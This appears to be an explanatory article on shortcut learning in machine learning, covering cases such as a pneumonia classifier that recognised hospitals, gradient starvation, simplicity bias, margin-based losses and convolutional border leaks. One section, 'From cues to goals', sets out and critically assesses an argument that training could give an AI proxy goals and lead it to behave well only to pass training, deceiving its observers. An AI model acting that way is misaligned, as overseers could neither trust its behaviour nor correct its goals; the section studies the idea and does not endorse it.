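# Preventing shortcut learning through model architecture, training data and human feedback

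## What a shortcut is and why training data alone cannot rule it out

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that does well on a model's training data, and on new data of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. For example, a model that labels a photograph "cow" because there is grass in it does well on farm pictures and badly on a picture of a cow on a beach. The intended solution is the rule the designers wanted, which in this case responds to the animal. A cue is any property of the input that a rule can use, such as grass or the outline of a cow. Researchers also call the problem spurious correlation, dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face.

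*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained on 4,000 images, half showing a star and half a moon. Every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter of its image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. At least three cues could therefore separate the stars from the moons: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and position. Most people would use shape. The network was fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before, and it labelled all the training images correctly. On 2,000 new images in which stars and moons could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to 51.0 per cent, about chance, because it had learned to use position.

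### Training, and the rules it can end at

A neural network is a function f with many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and each setting of the parameters is a different rule for turning inputs into outputs. Training begins from a random setting. A loss function ℓ measures how far the network's output on an example lies from the correct label, and training tries to lower the average over the n training examples:

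L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Gradient descent does this by repeatedly moving the parameters a small step in the direction in which L falls fastest: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step. L is computed from outputs and labels, with no term for shape or position.

Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules into four sets, each inside the one before. The widest holds every rule, including useless ones such as "star whenever there is a white pixel", which labels every image a star. The second holds the rules that fit the training data, some of which are just stored answers for particular images. The third holds the rules that also pass an ordinary test, which uses new examples drawn at random from the same source as the training data ("independent and identically distributed" data). Rules based on shape, pixel count or position all belong to this set. The innermost set holds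 the intended solution, which also passes an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test but fails the out-of-distribution test.

An out-of-distribution test checks only the cues that it varies. The researchers also trained a convolutional network, a design that makes position hard to use, and it scored 100 per cent on the scattered stars and moons, which rules out position as the cue. But the network may have relied on the number of white pixels rather than shape, because the stars still had more of them than the moons. Only a test with randomised sizes would distinguish these two rules.

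### A classifier that recognised the hospital

The best-known real case comes from chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2 per cent of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, so the hospital alone was a fair guide to the diagnosis.

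The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Ranking the two-hospital test images only by which hospital they came from gave 0.861.

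The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from the two training hospitals. Its heatmaps showed a strong response to a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so painting over the token would not have removed the cue.

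A further experiment by Zech and colleagues comes closer to showing cause. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rate was 5 per cent at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and was 0.641 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because they rest on only 39 pneumonia images, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be due to chance.

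A model can base part of a decision on a shortcut and the rest on something else. The network that learned from both hospitals scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, where knowing the hospital is no help, so it had learned something else as well. Some of that was probably pneumonia, but not necessarily all, because a network could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards, and their pneumonia rates differed. Retellings tend to overstate the shortcut's role. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, write that the model managed its predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

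Newer and much larger models still have this problem. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that GPT-5-generation models beat chance on medical questions that require an image, even with the image removed. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still found answer wording and other cues that let a model answer without using the intended image finding.

### Why the loss cannot settle the matter

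The stars and moons suggest a general argument:

1. The shortcut and the intended solution give the same output on every training example.
2. The loss depends on a rule only through its outputs on the training examples.
3. So the two rules have the same loss, and the loss gives no reason to end at one rather than the other.
4. Training ends somewhere all the same, so something other than fit to the data must decide where.

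That something is the inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. The architecture, the form of the loss and the optimisation method all contribute to it. Designers often add a penalty on large parameters to the loss. This penalty is also part of the inductive bias because it expresses an assumption of theirs, so it is not an exception to premise 2.

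The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the 2020 paper, concludes that there is no reason to expect the network to favour either shape or position. The training data gives no such reason, but the network's architecture can. The fully connected and convolutional networks were trained on the same images with the same loss and optimiser, yet they learned different rules. Common networks also have a simplicity bias, a tendency to fit data with simple functions, which can make them more likely to learn a shortcut.

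Adding more data of the same kind does not help. If a million extra images all have the stars in their usual two quarters, position and shape still agree in every one. The ordinary test cannot reveal the shortcut either, because position and shape also agree in the test images.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the ordinary test. But on pairs where the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"), their scores ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent.

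*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that fits premise 1 exactly. In it, 270 small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, learned to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. They could do this with either of two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing as opening brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point along the string. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and all the networks reached at least 99 per cent on the ordinary test. The networks then had to label strings such as ")(", which satisfy only the counting rule. One-layer networks never followed the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers followed either rule, depending on the random seed and on weight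 decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. A few one-layer networks labelled familiar strings correctly but labelled the unfamiliar ones by their first bracket, a rule that the training data contradict.

The argument also applies beyond neural networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a textbook model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Case counts from those weeks determine only the difference between β and 1/D, so many pairs of β and D fit them equally well, and these pairs can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

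The first premise is the most open to attack, because two rules seldom agree everywhere in real data; some cows do stand on beaches. A distinguishing example is one on which the shortcut and the intended solution give different answers. Once the training data contain some, the two rules can differ in loss. But if such examples are few, a large network can memorise them and keep the shortcut for everything else. Worse, the shortcut may have the lower loss. D'Amour and colleagues separate the ties described so far from cases in which an unwanted cue improves the ordinary score. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink with which surgeons had marked suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the surgeons' judgement, so the best score on that data requires using it. Similarly, a pneumonia network that ignored the hospital would have scored lower on the two-hospital test. A better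 inductive bias may resolve a tie without lowering the ordinary score, but when the shortcut improves that score, a remedy has to change the data or accept a lower score.

Preventing shortcut learning requires information that the original examples and their loss do not supply. Designers can build it into the architecture as an assumption about which cues may matter. They can also put it into the data, by adding examples that distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule or by breaking the link between the shortcut cue and the label. People can also supply it by judging the model's answers or the reasons behind them.

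### Failures that are not shortcuts

Overfitting is the problem most similar to shortcut learning. An overfitted model has memorised peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones from the same source, so the ordinary test reveals the problem. The pneumonia network passed that test. As Zech and colleagues point out, they guarded against overfitting by stopping training when performance on separate images from the same hospitals stopped improving, but this did not stop the network from using the hospital cue.

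Errors from a pure position rule follow a pattern that random errors do not. When stars and moons can appear anywhere, about half of them land in the quarters where training would have put them. The position rule gets those right and the others wrong, so its average accuracy is near 50 per cent, the same as coin-flipping. Only a breakdown by position separates the two, and it would show that the position rule's failures are predictable.

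A cue is not necessarily a shortcut just because people would not think of using it. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of predicting tides from the brightness of the night. Brightness does not cause tides, but the moon affects both. The relationship is stable, and a model that used it might do reasonably well. Statisticians would call the correlation spurious, but by the definition used here it is a shortcut only if it fails somewhere that matters, such as under heavy cloud.

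### Is texture a shortcut?

Reliance on texture is harder to fit to the definition. Standard image networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, and Geirhos and colleagues count this as an example of shortcut learning. But if a model is only ever given photographs of ordinary animals, whose fur and skin always match their species, classifying by texture never fails.

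The evidence has also changed since 2020. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the hybrid images skew the result towards texture because the borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object. They instead removed one cue at a time. A standard network kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, but 28 per cent when they destroyed local shape by cutting the image into small patches and shuffling them. Networks for satellite images did rely heavily on texture, probably because many of their classes, such as fields and residential areas, are textures, so it would be strange to call texture a shortcut there.

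Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on where people will use the model. A texture rule that never fails on animal photographs becomes a shortcut once people use the model on line drawings. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead defines a shortcut as reliance on any correlated feature that does not count as relevant to the task, whether or not it ever causes an error. If shortcuts are defined by failure, a test can settle whether a rule is one, but somebody must first say which conditions count. Requiring a rule to work under all conditions would make every correlation a shortcut because, as Bell and Wang point out, no rule generalises to every possible distribution.

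Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network trained to recognize collapsed lungs could learn to detect the tube instead. That rule might be good enough for sorting an archive of treated patients, but it is dangerous for diagnosis. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model might work at every hospital and still miss the patient in the emergency department who has no tube yet.

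"Intended" therefore refers to what people want from a model, and people want different things. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang reviewed, 44 per cent objected to a correlation because it fails to generalise, 36 per cent because it is irrelevant to the task, 28 per cent because it does harm and 18 per cent because a person would not use it; many gave more than one reason. Nobody can tell from the data alone which cue is intended. In a popular test set, models must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and researchers treat the water behind the bird as the shortcut. If the designers had wanted to sort the pictures by habitat, the water would be the intended cue and the bird would be the shortcut.

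## Why gradient descent prefers the shortcut

The inductive bias of neural networks often favours the shortcut, for which there are three common explanations. The first is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simpler rules, since the shortcut is often the simpler rule. The second is availability, meaning that the shortcut's cue may be larger or easier for the network to extract, as when grass fills more of a photograph than the cow does. The third is that the network learns the shortcut first, and once the shortcut predicts the labels, little training signal remains for learning anything else.

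The explanations are easy to confuse because they are often true at the same time. For example, grass is a simple cue, it fills the picture, and a network may learn it early. A model small enough to work out by hand helps separate the explanations.

### Two cues in a logistic regression

Logistic regression is a classifier with one weight per input and no hidden layers. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and give each example two inputs, x₁ = 10y and x₂ = y. The sign of either input is the label, so both inputs predict it perfectly and are equally simple. They differ only in size. The model computes a score, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and predicts the sign of s.

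The margin, m = ys, is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. Here m = 10w₁ + w₂ on every example. The usual loss for classification is the log-loss, also called cross-entropy, which is ln(1 + e^(−m)). One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δw₁ = η × 10 × g and Δw₂ = η × 1 × g, where g = 1/(1 + e^m).

At zero weights, m = 0 and g = 0.5. With a step size η of 0.1, the first step gives w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.05, so each weight grows in proportion to the size of its cue. The score multiplies each weight by its cue again, so the large cue contributes 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the margin and the small cue contributes 0.05, a ratio of 100 to 1. Further training keeps that ratio because both updates contain the same factor g. On an example where the cues disagree, with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = −1, the score is 4.95 and the prediction follows the large cue.

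The shared factor g also shrinks as the margin grows. After the first step, the margin is 5.05 and g has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.0064, so the second step adds only 0.0006 to the small cue's weight, w₂. If the small cue were the only input, g would still be about 0.49 and the second step would add 0.049. At that scale, w₂ would reach 1 in about 27 steps, compared with more than 10⁴⁰ steps when the large cue is present.

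This is gradient starvation, in which one cue loses its training signal once another cue already explains the labels. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined it formally in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They split a network's behaviour into independent directions, each with a strength sᵢ in the data and a response zᵢ in the trained network. Direction i starves direction j if dzⱼ/d(sᵢ²) < 0, meaning that strengthening i leaves the trained network less responsive to j. Using an approximation that treats the network as linear in its parameters, they proved that this happens when two directions of unequal strength overlap slightly. These directions need not match the cues a person would name. The two cues above never vary separately, so they would form a single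 direction in the formal analysis.

Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not make it use the vertical coordinate again.

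### When the large cue is sometimes wrong

Now suppose the large cue points the wrong way on 10 per cent of the examples while the small cue is always right, so the small cue is the intended one. The first step still favours the large cue, giving w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.05. The margin is then 4.05 on the ordinary examples and −3.95 on the exceptions, so g is 0.017 on the ordinary examples and 0.98 on the exceptions. The exceptions are only a tenth of the data, but they now contribute most of the gradient. The second step lowers w₁ by 0.083 and raises w₂ by 0.011. Only a rule that gives the small cue more influence than the large one can label every example correctly, and training eventually finds such a rule.

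So in a model with two inputs, the exceptions end the starvation, but a larger model can memorise them instead. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each of their examples had 300 inputs: a shortcut of size 10 that matched the label 90 per cent of the time, an intended cue of size 1 that always matched it, and 298 random numbers unrelated to the label. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10 per cent of the time.

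The model labelled every training example correctly but got less than 40 per cent of the test examples right. Its test accuracy was about 90 per cent where the shortcut held and about 30 per cent where it gave the wrong answer. The final loss was around 10⁻⁹, so training had not got stuck. Excess parameters, a common explanation, were not the cause either, because the model had fewer weights than training examples.

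Memorisation works here because each example's random numbers are almost unique to it. Suppose the noise weights include a small multiple of yᵢδᵢ for each exception i, where δᵢ is the list of its random numbers. Each of these terms raises its own exception's margin in proportion to d, the number of random inputs, but changes the other examples' margins only in proportion to √d. With enough random inputs, the model can correct the exceptions and keep the shortcut for everything else. New exceptions have new random numbers, so the corrections do not carry over to them.

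It is less obvious why training should end at the shortcut, since the intended cue alone could also bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Puli and colleagues trace this outcome to a known property of gradient descent. When a linear rule can separate the classes, the log-loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the weights approach the direction of the max-margin solution. That solution is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

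Keeping weights small favours large cues. To get a margin of 1, the model needs a weight of 1 on the intended cue but only 0.1 on the shortcut, and the squares of these weights are 1 and 0.01. Memorising the exceptions adds to the sum of squared weights, but the sum can still be below 1 if there are few exceptions and many random inputs. The researchers proved that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the intended cue when the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough random inputs.

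Both cues are linear, so simplicity cannot explain this result. Puli and colleagues add that simplicity bias describes what networks learn early and does not explain why they fail to learn the better cue later. Starvation alone does not explain it either. The exceptions supply a strong signal at first, but that signal disappears if the model reduces their loss by memorising them.

### Controlling the margin

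A model that relies on the shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut helps than where it misleads. A model that uses only the intended cue has the same margin everywhere. Puli and colleagues therefore replaced the log-loss with losses that are lowest when every margin equals some moderate value. They proved that a linear model with equal margins uses only the intended cue, provided that it has fewer weights than training examples. One of their four losses is

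ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−m)) + λm².

As the margin grows, the first term falls and the penalty rises, so beyond some point extra confidence increases the loss. Pezeshki and colleagues had already proposed this penalty, which they called spectral decoupling, to counter gradient starvation. Another loss is the ordinary log-loss up to a threshold and its mirror image beyond it.

Puli and colleagues tested the losses on three datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to recognise the type of bird and the shortcut is the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments and the shortcut is the mention of certain demographic groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. In each cell, the first figure is for models whose settings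 the researchers chose using validation data labelled for the shortcut, and the second is for models tuned without those labels. Just Train Twice is an earlier method that trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log-loss | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
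| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Mirrored log-loss | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

The second figures matter more, because developers can label data for a shortcut only if they already know what it is. Without the labels, margin control keeps most of its advantage, but Just Train Twice does worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets. The figures are averages of only two runs, and the 72.8 for ordinary training on CelebA has a standard deviation of 9.4. On that dataset, changing the learning rate and weight decay moved the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think that large values of both stop the margins from growing, and so unintentionally have some of the same effect as margin control.

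Margin control assumes that the intended cue determines the label, as hair colour does in CelebA. It helps less when the shortcut, such as the surgeons' ink in the skin-cancer images, adds real information.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute that the pursuit of large margins is the whole cause. They analysed linear networks on data that fall into clusters, most of which share the shortcut. As the penalty λ grows, spectral decoupling leads to the same decision boundary as squared error, a loss that already punishes overconfidence. But squared error also favours the majority. If the cluster centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, the weight on cluster k's direction has size

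πₖ/(v + πₖ),

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 90 and 10 per cent of the data. If v is 1, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09. If v is close to zero, both weights are close to 1 and the majority has no advantage.

The two analyses are compatible because they assume different data. Puli and colleagues assume that the intended cue has the same size in every example, so a rule that uses it alone gives equal margins. Lim and colleagues assume clusters of varied examples, for which no linear rule gives exactly equal margins. Real photographs also vary, which may be why margin control improves worst-group accuracy without bringing it near 100 per cent.

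### Simple cues

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) varied the simplicity of the cues, which they measured by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from a cue. The boundary needs one piece if one class has positive values and the other has negative values. It needs four if the classes alternate across five separate bands of values.

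Their best-known test uses collages, each with a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. One class always pairs the digit 0 with a car, and the other always pairs the digit 1 with a truck, so a network could use either half of the image or both to tell the classes apart. A linear model reaches 99.9 per cent accuracy when trained on the digits alone but only 68.9 per cent when trained on the photographs alone, which makes the digits a much simpler cue.

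After training the networks on 50,000 collages, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the photograph made essentially no difference to the networks' performance, while replacing the digit reduced it to chance. The networks had learned nothing usable from the photographs, even though the photographs almost fully predicted the label.

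The bias can even lower the ordinary test score. In another of their datasets, one input needed only one cut but was uninformative on a tenth of the examples, so it could give at most 95 per cent accuracy. Each of the other 49 inputs needed four cuts but could give 100 per cent on its own. The networks still relied on the simple input. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

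Gradient descent may prefer simple cues partly because it learns them first. Suppose a cue is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1, equally often, for the other. The product of cue and label averages to zero over the examples, so the first step of a logistic regression would not change the cue's weight. A network can use such a cue, but only after it forms hidden units that distinguish 0 from both −1 and +1. By then, learning a cue that separates the classes with a single threshold may already have reduced the shared factor g to almost nothing.

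In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of simple objects in three classes. Colour, size, shape and orientation always changed together, so each cue alone identified the class perfectly. The researchers then tested the networks on every combination of the cues. A fully connected network and a vision transformer used colour almost exclusively and scored about 33 per cent, which is chance, when the correct answer depended on any other cue. A convolutional network also relied mainly on colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking was much the same across ten random starting points. When the researchers left colour out, size ranked first.

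The complexity of a cue can be estimated by finding the smallest version of the convolutional network that learns it with less than 1 per cent training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The network preferred the cues in the same order, starting with colour. The proposed explanation is that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones. An earlier theoretical result puts the probability that a random setting produces a function f at no more than about 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants.

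That bound applies to random settings, but gradient descent follows a particular path, so the researchers also started training from slightly altered copies of networks that used shape, size or orientation. The larger the alterations, the more often training produced networks that used colour, which suggests that colour solutions occupy more of the space that gradient descent can reach. But the experiment does not fully separate simplicity from availability, because colour covers every pixel of the object and a small network may find it easy for that reason too.

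### Available cues

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues separated a cue's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability. They generated data with an intended cue that was right 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable, then made the shortcut more available by enlarging it. Even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent, because both cues carry information, so they counted only reliance beyond the ideal classifier's as bias.

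When the two cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the larger one. If the shortcut was large enough, they relied on it more even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with network depth. A standard image network showed the same bias on images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, favouring whichever shape covered more pixels. In the Waterbirds dataset, shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on birds shown against the "wrong" background.

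Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for a wide two-layer network. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product aμ, where a is the cue's size and μ is the distance from each class average to the boundary, in standard deviations. Suppose the intended cue is right 90 per cent of the time (μ = 1.28) and the shortcut is right 85 per cent of the time (μ = 1.04). By this rule, the network favours the shortcut if it is at least 24 per cent larger than the intended cue. The rule predicts which cue the network favours but not how strongly.

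Their linear models showed little bias, unlike the hand calculation, because neither of their cues was perfect, so one finite set of weights gave the lowest loss. If a cue is ten times larger, a linear model ends up with a tenth of the weight on it, and the cue's contribution to the score stays the same. When a linear rule can separate the classes perfectly, no finite set of weights minimizes the loss, so the weights keep growing in a direction that depends on the size of the cues. In networks with nonlinear hidden units, the bias appeared even with imperfect cues.

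### Random batches

Each training step usually uses a small random batch of examples rather than the whole dataset. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that this randomness works against shortcuts. Their model treats each example as a player in a game with two strategies, depending on whether the example's gradient mainly strengthens the part of the network that detects the intended cue or the part that detects the shortcut. The payoff is the fall in the example's own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population of examples, though examples occasionally switch strategies at random.

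Suppose most examples start with the shortcut strategy and a few follow the intended cue. If each step uses the whole dataset, those few are always a small minority, and in the model the population settles on the shortcut. If each step uses a random batch, those few sometimes land in the same batch. Batches that contain any of them contain, on average, a higher share of them than the whole dataset does. This raises their payoff, and the population in the model then settles on the intended cue.

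The proofs rest on strong assumptions, including that separate subnetworks for the two cues already exist. The experimental support comes from coloured digits whose colour matched the label 90 per cent of the time. Training on batches of 128 gave 98.06 per cent test accuracy, compared with 97.10 per cent for the whole dataset at once, but the test data had the same link between colour and label as the training data, so the difference is weak evidence about reliance on colour. Smaller batches also reduced a direct measure of shortcut bias. Adding random noise to the images increased it, which fits Puli and colleagues' account, because noise helps a network to memorise the exceptions. Small batches do not always prevent shortcut learning, since Shah and colleagues also trained with stochastic gradient descent and their networks ignored the photographs completely.

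### From cues to goals

Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, have extended gradient starvation to an AI's goals. They predict that training will produce a proxy goal, which earns reward in training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each step of gradient descent reduces the loss from where the network is now. It does not prepare for a better solution that would pay off only later.
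2. The intended goal usually depends on an abstract concept, which a network can represent only after it has learned simpler ones. Until then, training builds rules on simpler things that correlate with the goal.
3. Once these rules perform well, little signal remains for rebuilding the network's behaviour around the intended concept, even after the network can represent it.
4. Later the network acquires a general ability to plan. Training attaches this ability to the existing rules, which turn into proxy goals.
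5. Better planning improves performance more than better goals do, so training mostly improves the planning.
6. Eventually the system understands how its training works and behaves well in order to do well in training. Its proxy goals then no longer cost it reward, so training stops correcting them.

The first step is a fair description of gradient descent. The experiments on classifiers support the claims about early rules and lost signal, but classifiers do not have goals in the relevant sense, so applying those claims here is already an extrapolation. The steps from the arrival of planning onwards are speculative, because they assume that planning appears late and fairly suddenly, that simple rules become fixed as goals, and that training improves abilities faster than it corrects goals.

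The hand calculation also points to a weakness in the argument. Starvation ends when the shortcut starts to make mistakes that raise the loss significantly, unless the model can memorise the examples it gets wrong. The argument partly covers this, since a stronger planner would pursue its proxy goal into situations where it conflicts with the intended one, and training would then correct the proxy goal. The pessimistic conclusion depends on the period in which training can make this correction being short, and nobody has measured how long it would last.

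One reply is that gradient descent's short-sightedness is only part of the problem. Developers can only collect examples in which observers think an AI did what people want, whether or not it did. A perfect training method would fit those examples too, and could produce a system that deceives the observers. Another reply is that an AI rewarded for following commands literally will at best learn to follow them literally.

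The reply about observers also lists three ways to intervene. Designers could choose training data that makes sensible rules easy for gradient descent to find. They could use human feedback to define good behaviour, including feedback on how people want the system to model them. Or they could change the system's priors, its built-in assumptions, so that training starts from building blocks that resemble human concepts.

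## Architectures that make a shortcut impossible to learn

Gradient descent can only find a rule that the network can express with some setting of its parameters. Designers can therefore rule out a shortcut by choosing an architecture in which no setting of the parameters uses the cue that the shortcut relies on. Such a network cannot compute the shortcut, however strongly simplicity bias or gradient starvation favours it.

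The usual way to state a hard constraint is as an invariance. Let T be a transformation that changes only the cue, such as a shift that moves everything in an image to the left. A network f is invariant to a set of transformations if

f_θ(T(x)) = f_θ(x) for every input x and every T in the set.

The constraint is hard if the equation holds for every θ. An unconstrained network can also satisfy the equation at its final trained parameters, but the equation might not hold after further training.

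A related property is equivariance, f(T(x)) = T(f(x)), meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, give the example of a molecule. Rotating it leaves its energy unchanged but rotates the forces on its atoms, so a network should be invariant if it predicts energy and equivariant if it predicts forces. Designers often build an invariant network from equivariant layers followed by one invariant step.

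### How convolution and pooling remove position

Convolutional networks follow this recipe for shifts. In the stars-and-moons task, it works as follows:

1. A filter is a small grid of weights. The network slides it across the image and computes a weighted sum at each place, always with the same weights. In one dimension, the response at place t is y[t] = Σ w[j] x[t − j], where j runs from −k to k.
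2. Moving the star s pixels turns x[t] into x[t − s]. The response becomes Σ w[j] x[t − s − j], which is y[t − s]. The filter gives the same responses as before, s pixels further along, so the layer is equivariant.
3. Global max pooling keeps only the largest response of each filter and discards where it occurred. The largest response is the same before and after the move. Global average pooling has the same effect.
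4. The final classifier receives one number per filter. These numbers are the same for a star in the top right and a star in the top left, so the classifier must give both the same label.

The position rule would label the two stars differently, and this network can't do that with any choice of weights. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel, so it can follow the rule by putting positive weights on the quarters where the stars were.

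### The leak at the border

This derivation assumes that the image has no edges. Geirhos and colleagues are right that convolution makes location harder to use, but wrong to write in a footnote of the same article that a convolutional network "by design" could not take the position shortcut.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same patch in either the top left or the bottom right of an image and trained a network to classify which location it was in. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5 × 5 filter, followed by global max pooling. By the argument above, it should have done no better than chance, but it classified the images perfectly.

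Suppose a filter shifts a strip of five pixels one place to the left. If the only bright pixel is at place 3, it appears in the output at place 2, so the largest response is 1. If it is at place 1, it moves off the strip, so the largest response is 0. The pooled number is therefore different when the bright pixel is at the left edge than when it is anywhere else. Most networks have this problem because they use zero padding, which fills in the missing pixels beyond the border with zeros to keep each layer's output the same size as its input.

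One layer can detect only objects close to the image's edge, but stacked layers reach much further. ResNet-18, a standard image network, could still tell the two corners apart with a black border 128 pixels wide added to the image. That width exceeds the distance from any point in a typical 224-pixel photograph to its nearest edge, which is at most 112 pixels.

Kayhan and van Gemert also tested whether networks would use this leak as a shortcut. The task was to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In training, pairs with red on the left were always near the top of the image, and pairs with green on the left were always near the bottom. Shifting the whole image does not change which block is on the left, so an invariant network can still do the task. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

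| Treatment of the border | Positions as in training | Positions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Zero padding | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Circular padding | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Full convolution | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The networks without padding almost completely ignored the order of the blocks. Circular padding joins opposite edges of the image, which stops the leak but treats distant pixels as adjacent. Full convolution enlarges the output to keep responses that would otherwise fall outside it. Both score lower on the familiar positions because they cannot use the shortcut.

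Islam, Kowal and Jia (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, report instead that networks without padding cannot encode position. Counting how often a filter covers each pixel supports Kayhan and van Gemert. Without padding, a filter three pixels wide covers the first pixel of a strip from one place, the second from two and those in the middle from three, so it still covers pixels at the edge fewer times than those in the middle.

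Other kinds of padding do not solve the problem either. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), networks had to identify which cell of a grid contained a small photograph, using only the output of global average pooling. They were 100 per cent accurate on grids of up to 7 × 7 cells, whether the padding was zeros, a reflection of the image or repeated edge pixels. Pooling discards where each filter responded but keeps each filter's output separate, and different filters had come to respond to different parts of the image. When the researchers randomly shuffled the filters' pooled outputs, accuracy on the 7 × 7 grid fell to between 21 and 24 per cent.

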